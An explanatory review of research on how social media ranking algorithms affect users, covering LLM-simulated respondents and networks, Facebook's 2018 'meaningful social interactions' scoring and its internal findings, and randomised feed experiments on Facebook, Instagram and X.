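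| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

An agent that knows only someone's demographic details therefore does barely better than predicting the most popular answer for everyone. Yet many simulations use such agents because the details are easy to obtain. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents also overstate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Park and colleagues similarly found that the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among real people but 0.57 among demographic agents. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced the agents' correlation to 0.38.

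The agents did worse at predicting what people do. In the economic games, their average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.28 from guessing the average choice every time. More information about the person didn't help, and the agents' choices were closer than people's to those that maximise earnings. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical post about simulated respondents, points out that measuring opinion is a very different task from forecasting an outcome that someone can later count. Designers mostly need such forecasts, so the agents' poor predictions of behaviour are a serious problem for anyone releasing a product. After collecting the data, Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, which develops such simulations.

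### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments offer a more direct test, because they show how people's answers change when the experimenter changes something. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans who saw one version of a text or another, and used the difference between the average answers for each version as the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply remembering results.

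When a version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that GPT-4 ranked the effects well but predicted them to be about twice as large as they were. Correlation doesn't measure this error. If GPT-4 predicts that two messages will shift opinion by 8 and 4 points and they shift it by 4 and 2, the correlation is perfect. A designer would choose the right message but overestimate its benefit. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the correlation was 0.92 for the best-informed agents, but their effects were typically 4.9 times too large. For demographic agents, the factor was 8.2.

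Accuracy also depends on the model and the question. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, those of 119 experts at 0.87, and those of the slightly older GPT-3.5 at only 0.07. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant and reproduced 76% of the main effects. *The AI interviewer* puts the figure at only 47% for interactions, which are effects that depend on a second condition. Interactions matter for social forecasts because a change to a feed may calm some users and anger others.

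Survey experiments mostly record people's answers on a form, while field experiments observe people in their ordinary surroundings. *The AI interviewer* reports that a method by Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted about 78% of outcomes across 276 field experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* gives the same accuracy for work of this kind but calls it highly uneven, with worse results on gender and on countries outside the West. In nearly all these tests, the model predicts how people respond to something researchers present to them, but what happens on a social media site also depends on how users respond to each other.

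### A social network without people

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small social network to study such interactions. GPT-4o-mini simulated 500 users with profiles from a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Each user's feed had ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, favoring posts that others had often reposted.

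The network soon developed problems that people often complain about in real ones. Only about 8% of follows crossed party lines, and a tenth of the users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users also attracted slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms that other researchers had proposed, running each version five times. They made each reform more extreme than a company would accept.

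| Change to the site | Followers of the most popular user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | Much more equal attention; partisan users gain influence |
| Rarely reposted posts first | 132 | Somewhat more equal attention |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | Almost none |
| More posts that software rates as empathetic or reasoned | 168 | About 13% of follows cross party lines; partisan users lose influence; attention slightly more concentrated overall |
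| Hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | Almost none |

No reform solved all three problems, and some made one of them worse. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the trouble may lie in the basic design of social media rather than the ranking algorithm, because a repost both spreads a message and wins followers for its writer. Their simulation supports this only in part. Half of each feed on the original site favoured popular posts, although they describe the site as free of recommendation algorithms. When they removed that preference, the largest following shrank by almost three quarters. The division by party survived every reform, but the agents had been told their party. If they exaggerate partisan differences as much as the demographic agents of Park and colleagues, some of that division comes from the language model.

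### What the checks leave out

Earlier that year, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) had already criticised the field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, a review of 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable to the researchers, to paid online workers or to another language model. Most of the 35 studies ran their simulation only once, although the same prompt can produce different answers.

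Comparisons with real data often tested the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg ask for operational validity, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its purpose. Researchers who simulate a social network usually want to know what a new ranking rule would do, yet many checked whether the agents' posts read like human posts. Unless the rule depends on wording, researchers learn little from this check about when users respond to each other and what the site then shows them. Studies that did compare behaviour sometimes found large differences. In one simulation of Reddit, agents were more likely than people to follow an existing like or dislike on a comment.

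An even harder problem is that a language model learns from text that people wrote before the new system existed. GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments shows that it can handle new questions of a familiar type, but not that simulated agents would discover a new way to make money from a feed, as video makers do when they learn what gets views. The agents in the simulated network could only post, repost and follow, so they couldn't leave the site, start a business on it or invent a genre. The feed also didn't retrain on their behaviour, so the simulated site was not an adaptive system.

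Larooij and Törnberg defend their own simulation as a minimal model, meant to show that a few simple actions are enough to produce a pattern, as Schelling's model did for segregation. They present its findings as a starting point for further research. Their review contains a good objection to this defence, which is that Schelling's model explains something because anyone can follow its rules, but the reasons inside a language model are impossible to follow.

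### A comparison with a field experiment

A more modest defence is that simulations can help researchers choose which ideas to test on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) used 13,835 agents to compare ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. Each agent had a name, an age, a gender and a level of education. In each of 20 rounds it saw 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost or follow. With an ordinary feed, 1.1% of the agents' actions involved news. The share was 7.6% with two extra news posts in the feed, 12.0% with four, 15.0% with two under a celebrity's name, and 40.8% with two at or near the top.

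Li and colleagues checked the results for inserted posts against a 2024 field experiment in which other researchers had got YouTube to show people more news. There, each percentage point of extra news in the recommendations raised news's share of viewing by 1.36 points. The agents' figures were 1.33 with two extra posts and 1.11 with four. The agreement is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, because the figure would be close to 1 if people simply engaged with news as often as with anything else. Li and colleagues also measured clicks on Twitter posts, whereas the field experiment measured videos watched on YouTube, and the YouTube result was already known.

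The largest effect in the simulation is also the most doubtful. Even in the ordinary feed, 70% of the agents' actions involved the first three posts, whatever they were about. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll. The language model receives all 40 posts as one text and may give too much weight to the beginning. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of this effect.

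Li and colleagues describe a stronger test: publish the simulation's predictions first, then run the experiment on people. One of their results could be tested this way. Agents engaged with news posts about 50% more often when the posts appeared under a celebrity's name than when the same posts appeared under a news outlet's. Li and colleagues know of no comparable experiment with human users.

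## Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the personalised list users see when they open the site. It said the change would strengthen ties between friends and family. Within about a year, the company's own researchers reported that publishers and political parties had turned to angrier posts to keep their reach. These organizations could work out which posts the feed favoured and change what they produced to match, which the simulated users of Larooij and Törnberg could not do.

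Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to American authorities in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published some of them in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* and called the record "unfiltered, if fragmented".

### Two reasons for the change

Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. It would prioritize posts from friends and family over posts from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

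The documents also show a second reason for the change. The Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz made it public in September 2021 in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer personal posts for years. Facebook's teams never established why, but they suspected that professional video was crowding out ordinary users. They feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

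### How a post earned its score

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz's CNN report on the documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little more than a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual to estimate how much more people would post as a result, so the points partly reflected what keeps people posting.

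A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare, meaning one with at least about five words or, in some cases, a picture, earned 30. RSVPs earned 15 points according to Metz and 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz. Facebook then adjusted the total for closeness, multiplying it by 0.5 if the people interacting were connected only by a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

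These points measure interactions that have already happened, but a feed has to rank posts before the reader sees them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced together the ranking formula from the leaks and Facebook's public statements in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). In simplified form, it is

score = closeness × the sum, over all kinds of interaction, of (points × predicted probability)

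A machine-learning model predicted the probabilities from people's past behaviour, while employees chose the points and the closeness multipliers by hand. In an engineering post, Facebook (2021) confirmed that it used neural networks to make the predictions and combined the predictions in a weighted sum. The networks learn from what users did with earlier posts, many of which the feed had shown them, so the feed is an adaptive system. Facebook did not say in the engineering post how often it retrained the networks, and the 2018 versions may have been different.

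Suppose that a local newspaper publishes a photo of the town's new playground and a column that calls the playground a waste of money. The model makes these predictions for one reader:

| Interaction | Points | Photo | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 4% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 5% |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.5% | 4% |
| **Score before closeness** | | **0.475** | **1.54** |

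Among 100 such readers, the photo would draw 23 interactions and the column 14, yet the column scores more than three times as high because comments contribute 1.2 of its 1.54 points. The formula has no term for anger, and a comment that praises the playground earns the same 30 points as an insult, but people who disagree tend to write more comments.

The closeness adjustment helps friends' posts. If the newspaper counts as a stranger, the column's score drops to 0.46. A friend's photo with the same predictions as the newspaper's photo would score 0.475, slightly more than the column, assuming that interactions between friends count in full. But if a friend reshares the column and Facebook treats the argument underneath as one between friends, the column's score returns to 1.54.

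The ranking also included downstream MSI, which raised a post's position if the model predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Hagey and Horwitz do not give the formula, but a rough version shows its effect. If each reshare reaches 100 more people like the first reader, the next link in the chain adds 0.005 × 100 × 0.475 = 0.24 points to the photo's score and 0.01 × 100 × 1.54 = 1.54 points to the column's, before closeness is factored in. This raises the ratio of the column's score to the photo's from about 3 to more than 4.

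### What Facebook's researchers found

The change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 indicated that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. One exception was India, where staff had found in April that the new ranking was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones, and by the end of September the company was mixing more video into the feed in 11 countries.

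Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook by email that the ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, so he had an interest in blaming the ranking. But in November a Facebook researcher checked his complaint against the company's data and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

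Other analysts wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares, and concluded that giving reshares so much weight was amplifying angry voices. In 2019, data scientists also confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook had made each reaction worth five likes in 2017, and that an employee had asked whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts.

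The evidence about politics came mainly from interviews. Facebook researchers travelled to several European countries to talk to political parties and reported what they heard in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers also wrote that the pressure was affecting parties' policies, according to CBS News' *European political parties complained Facebook is forcing them to take more extreme positions*. They heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

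### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Staff proposed many changes over the next two years. These are the best documented:

| Date | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Show fewer "deep reshares", from people the reader neither knows nor follows | A data scientist's proposal; Facebook later introduced a version in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |
| First half of 2020 | Cut the weight of reshares to 1.5 | Adopted, but comments kept a high weight |
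| Spring 2020 | Remove downstream MSI for political and health posts | Adopted after tests showed less false content |
| April 2020 | Remove it for other posts too | Zuckerberg declined to do so broadly if it reduced interactions |
| About October 2020 | Cut the weight of the angry reaction from 1.5 to 0 | Adopted |
| August 2021 | Give predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts | Facebook expanded its tests |

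Anna Stepanov, who led the team behind the April 2020 proposal, reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". He was therefore judging the repair by the same score that had produced the problem.

The broader version had a practical argument in its favour, because Facebook had to recognise political posts to treat them differently, and its software missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook post, announced a one-month trial in most of those countries that would remove downstream MSI for all content and add two other limits on reshares. A colleague replied that the data linking long chains of reshares to misinformation came only from the United States.

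At least one fix avoided the trade-off that Zuckerberg feared. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. Facebook also sometimes halved the score of a post that its software judged harmful, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top anyway. Narayanan thinks the 2020 weights probably backfired too, because they cut the value of reshares but not comments, which gave authors another reason to start arguments.

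Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that Facebook made the 2021 change because ranking by engagement had more drawbacks than benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. The company later demoted news more generally. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects using 5.2 million posts by 40 news organizations.

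### Facebook's defence

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the 2018 change was not a "sea change", since the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said a significant amount of internal and external research had gone into it, and that before launch Facebook had run three tests on a subset of users, with the new scoring at different strengths. Backstrom argued that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system, which is why the company has a team to limit the damage.

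Facebook also denied that it was to blame for political division. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that some American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Dani Lever, a spokeswoman, argued that Facebook could not be the chief cause because polarisation was not rising everywhere the site was popular. Zuckerberg said that stirring up anger for profit made no sense because advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content.

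These are reasonable answers to the claim that Facebook caused the world's divisions. The company's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the new scoring gave authors an incentive to provoke arguments and that some had acted on it. That could be true even if a country was already divided and no one at Facebook wanted the result.

### What outsiders could check

The documents show how Facebook set the weights, what its researchers told their superiors, and which fixes the company made or delayed. They are much weaker evidence that the ranking changed politics, because the political parties were describing their own conduct, and blaming the algorithm is a convenient way to explain negative campaigning.

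The explanation is hard to verify, as the case of Poland shows. The analytics firm Sotrender examined the main parties' public posts for a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). Negative posts became more likely to get many shares after 2018. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the ruling Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after the change. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the political conflict took place elsewhere. Sotrender also couldn't identify the party that had reported a shift to 80% negative posts, because Facebook's researchers had left out its name.

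Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, tried to estimate what would have happened without the change. They collected the lists of public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, sampled those pages and groups, and used a language model to classify their posts as political or non-political. They then fitted a statistical model to the period before the change and projected the political share of posts forward. The actual share was 15.5% above the projection in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth. The number of political posts hardly changed, so non-political posts must have become scarcer. If 18 in every 100 posts would otherwise have been political, the first-year result implies about 69 non-political posts for every 18 political ones, instead of 82.

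Zaman and colleagues conclude that the ranking filtered out posts that provoked little discussion. But their data cover what pages published, not what Facebook showed people, so the drop suggests that pages published less of what no longer reached readers. In the projection, any other change after January 2018 that the model didn't include also counts as an effect of the ranking. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) had the same difficulty in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, which used data that Facebook released. Engagement with American news sites fell until the end of 2017 and then rose for two years. The timing is consistent with an effect of the ranking, but they state that they cannot determine from their analysis how much of the rise it caused.

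*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025), a study of Facebook posts in six countries, found that negative news, especially about politics, attracted fewer reactions and comments than other news and about as many shares. This counts against the simpler theory that the feed favors the posts that sound angriest. It is compatible with what Facebook's researchers found, because they had looked at the tone of the comments, not of the post. BuzzFeed's list, for example, was light-hearted but started thousands of arguments.

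### Why tests on readers missed the authors

Before the launch, Facebook ran its three tests on a subset of users, so authors had no reason yet to write for the new scoring. The tests could show whether readers commented more on existing posts, but not what a political party's social media team would publish once it learned that each comment counted as much as 30 likes.

After the launch, publishers had strong reasons to adapt. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and that of Topix, a local forum site, fell by 53%. Mosseri had told publishers in his announcement that posts which prompted conversation would lose less traffic. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Many publishers could not simply leave Facebook. The Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change*, based on 21 interviews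 at European newspapers and broadcasters, found that they still put most of their social media effort into Facebook, even though its changes frustrated them.

A longer test would not have solved the problem. Once authors have adapted, readers who still have the old ranking also see the angrier posts, so comparing the two groups does not measure the change they share. Narayanan argues that, for this reason, experiments on users miss harms to public debate in general. The same limit applies to later experiments that gave randomly chosen users a different feed. Facebook's planned trial in countries at risk of violence would have covered only 4% of users there, including the comparison group. It could have shown whether those users saw less inflammatory material, but authors would have had little reason to stop producing it.

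Ignoring how creators respond to a ranking can matter even to a company that cares only about engagement. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who divide their effort between making good posts and using tricks that attract clicks. When the model includes their response, a site may get more engagement by ranking posts on something other than engagement.

Comparing whole countries could have measured that response if Facebook had assigned rankings to countries at random. By September 2018 it was using different rankings in different countries, including the 11 with more video. But it had chosen each ranking to suit how people in that country used the site, so any later difference in politics could have come from differences that already existed between the countries.

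## Experiments that switched feed algorithms on and off

Since 2020, academic researchers have run several randomised experiments on social media feeds to test whether ranking affects people's political views. Two of them compare a feed ranked by the company's algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. On Facebook and Instagram, turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on political attitudes. On X, formerly Twitter, turning it on moved opinions on current issues in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back.

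### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let 17 academics work with its own researchers to study the 2020 American election. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. CSMaP is a New York University research centre whose co-director helped lead the project. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, an independent observer, as calling the studies rigorous but saying that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

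Guess and colleagues published the chronological-feed experiment in *Science* in 2023. They recruited American adults through invitations at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random share of those who agreed got a chronological feed and the rest kept the ordinary one.

The change had large effects on what people saw and did. Iyer reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the two sites, liked and commented less, and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, 48.1% of the posts they saw came from politically like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% in the ordinary feed. They saw about half as much uncivil content there, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. They also saw more political content, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023).

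Guess and colleagues expected the chronological feed to make people less polarised, less informed about the campaign and less active in politics. They found no significant change in polarisation, knowledge or turnout. One measure was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

A post on the blog tecunningham (2023) compares this null result with the long-term growth of affective polarisation in the United States. The estimated effect on affective polarisation was below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error about as large. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or 0.0275 a year, so the experiment could have missed an effect equal to a typical year's growth. People answered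 the attitude questions after an average of only a month and a half with the new feed.

Two other experiments in the project ran over the same three months. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which lowered their knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations but did not measurably change polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports the other, which cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable change in eight attitudes.

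### When the comparison feed changes during the test

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had changed Facebook's ordinary feed during the chronological-feed experiment, in which Guess and colleagues used the ordinary feed as their comparison. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed's ranking to limit false claims of election fraud. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, the changes were meant to slow viral content and moderate inflammatory posts more strictly.

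Randomisation still made the two groups alike on average, so the difference between them measures the effect of having one feed instead of the other during those weeks. The result may not apply to a normal month, when the ordinary feed ranks posts differently.

Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day. If the emergency measures began that day, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they also caused the whole fall and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the share of untrustworthy content would have been roughly 32% lower in the ordinary feed, instead of 40.9%. If the measures had covered the whole experiment, the same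 calculation would give about 22%.

So the ordinary feed probably still did better on this measure, but by a smaller margin. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop. Their objection also bears less directly on attitudes. But if Meta had made the ordinary feed calmer than usual, the finding of no difference in polarisation is weaker evidence about the feed people normally see.

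Guess and colleagues replied with their own letter. They had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but they had not reported that the system changed partway through. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the measures publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

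Feeds that retrain on users' behaviour change during a three-month test even without emergency measures. The academics registered their plans in advance, but companies publish no comparable record of changes to their ranking algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public, and that a company could conceivably improve its ranking algorithm while it knows researchers are studying it. If Meta had published a dated list of the major changes, Guess and colleagues could have analysed the weeks before and after each one separately.

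### Turning the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help. In 2023, X users could choose between a "For you" tab, which the algorithm ranked, and a chronological "Following" tab. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it. The study took place between July and September and lasted about seven weeks for each participant. It was completed by 4,965 active American users, about 85% of whom said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

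Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. The study separately measures the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and of turning it off for the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Outcome | Share among people who stayed on the chronological feed | Effect of turning the algorithm on | Effect of turning it off |
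|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | 33.4% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

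All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. The margins of error are wide, though, and the effect for the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere between 0.8 and 10.2 points. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved the average answer 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Democrats' views hardly changed, so most of the shift came from Republicans and independents. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

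### Why turning it off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues compared users' chronological and algorithmic feeds on X to find which posts the ranking model favoured, without examining the model itself. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% of those in the algorithmic feeds. The algorithmic feeds had larger shares of posts from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feeds), conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%) and liberal posts (33.0%, compared with 32.0%).

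The algorithmic feed also included posts from accounts that the user did not follow. Some participants began to follow conservative activists they found this way, so those activists' posts also appeared in their chronological feeds. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, 24% of the posts in people's chronological feeds came from conservative accounts, compared with about 15% for people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off at that point would stop the ranking but would not change which accounts people followed.

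As in Brown and colleagues' models of populations with memory, someone who returns to a chronological feed after a year of recommendations does not get their old feed back.

This may reconcile the two studies. Facebook and Instagram users had spent years with algorithmic feeds by 2020, so Guess and colleagues measured only the effect of turning the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues also found no political effect from turning it off. If people keep the opinions they formed and the accounts they followed while the algorithm was on, neither result rules out that the algorithm influenced them earlier.

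The explanation is plausible but has gaps. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the results held, but they could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger desire for control. They also did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same participants, so the conclusion that exposure has lasting effects combines evidence from two groups. The data on followed accounts cover only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, and an effect of 3.7 points among them amounts to about ten extra people following a conservative account. Finally, X and Facebook are different sites, and nobody in the Meta project turned an algorithm on for people who had not been using one.

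Gauthier and colleagues also cite experiments in which people stopped using Facebook and so no longer saw the accounts they followed. In a 2018 experiment, a month off Facebook reduced an index of political polarisation. However, according to the tecunningham post, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant if the index leaves out one question, which asked how often people had seen news that explained their own party's view rather than the other's. In 2020, leaving Facebook for six weeks before the election reduced Trump's net vote among participants, but not by enough to meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

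### Reordering a feed without the company's help

Switching between two existing feeds changes many things at once, including how much news, entertainment and politics people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wanted to change only one kind of content.

The researchers used a browser extension, a small program that participants installed in Chrome or Edge. When a participant opened the "For you" feed on X, the extension intercepted the posts before they appeared and sent them to the researchers' server. There a language model identified the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. The server then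 returned the posts in a new order. This process added about three seconds to the feed's initial loading time. The method required neither X's agreement nor a legal right to its data.

The study covered 1,256 American X users during the 2024 election campaign. They used their normal feed for three days and then spent a week in one of two experiments. The first moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of its 727 participants, and the second added extra hostile posts for half of its 529. Moving the posts down made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and adding posts made them feel 2.5 degrees colder. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but these differences were gone by the survey after the experiment. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts.

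The estimates are imprecise, since the effect of moving posts down could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The two experiments also had about equally large effects even though one cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by 23%, so it is hard to predict what a milder or stronger change to the feed would do.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used an extension for much longer. It tested five rankings for up to six months around the 2024 election, on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. Some rankings moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, some replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and one added news from reliable outlets. The table compares the effects on affective polarisation in the four studies.

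| Study | People and duration | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 3 months | Algorithm off | Below 0.03 standard deviations, not significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, 7 weeks | Algorithm on or off | Close to zero |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, 1 week | Fewer or more hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
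| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three sites, up to 6 months | Five rankings, results combined | 0.027 standard deviations lower; gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The results conflict less than they appear to. The Meta experiment had enough participants to detect effects of 0.032 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed one as small as Stray and colleagues found. The true effects could be the same size even though one team reported no measurable effect and the other a reduction. However, the measures are not identical, and Stray and colleagues found significant effects on only three of their ten main outcomes, with none on well-being or knowledge of the news.

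Tucker and Allen (2025) warn in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that any of these findings may go out of date when a company changes its ranking. X already provides an example. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study which found that the feed favoured posts at odds with users' own values. The researchers suspect a feedback loop, in which people reply to posts they dislike and the algorithm learns to show them more such posts, but the study did not randomise anything, so it does not prove this. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026), X's former head of product said that the company had since cut recommendations of such posts roughly tenfold.

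The effect of replacing a ranked feed can vary from month to month, even when the ranking algorithm stays the same. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch from X's ranked feed to a chronological one and finds that the switch increases engagement in about a third of the months studied.

### What changes when everyone gets the new feed

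All four studies assigned feeds to individuals, while nearly everyone those individuals dealt with online kept the usual feed. Write Y(own feed, others' feed) for an average outcome, such as hostility towards the other party. The experiments estimate

individual effect = Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)

but a company that changes its feed for everyone causes

full effect = Y(new, new) − Y(old, old)

Suppose hostility averages 50 points under the old ranking and falls to 49 for a person who gets a calmer one. If everyone got the calmer ranking, people might see fewer hostile posts from friends, and writers might produce fewer because such posts no longer spread. Hostility might then fall to 46. The experiment would measure an effect of 1 point when the full effect is 4. The full effect could also be smaller than the measured effect if writers learned to phrase insults in ways the ranking software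 misses.

Adding more individual participants would make the estimate of 1 point more precise but no closer to 4. The algorithm can also affect people who have the chronological feed. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that these people still saw posts from friends who had found material through the algorithm. This makes the two groups more alike and could hide an effect.

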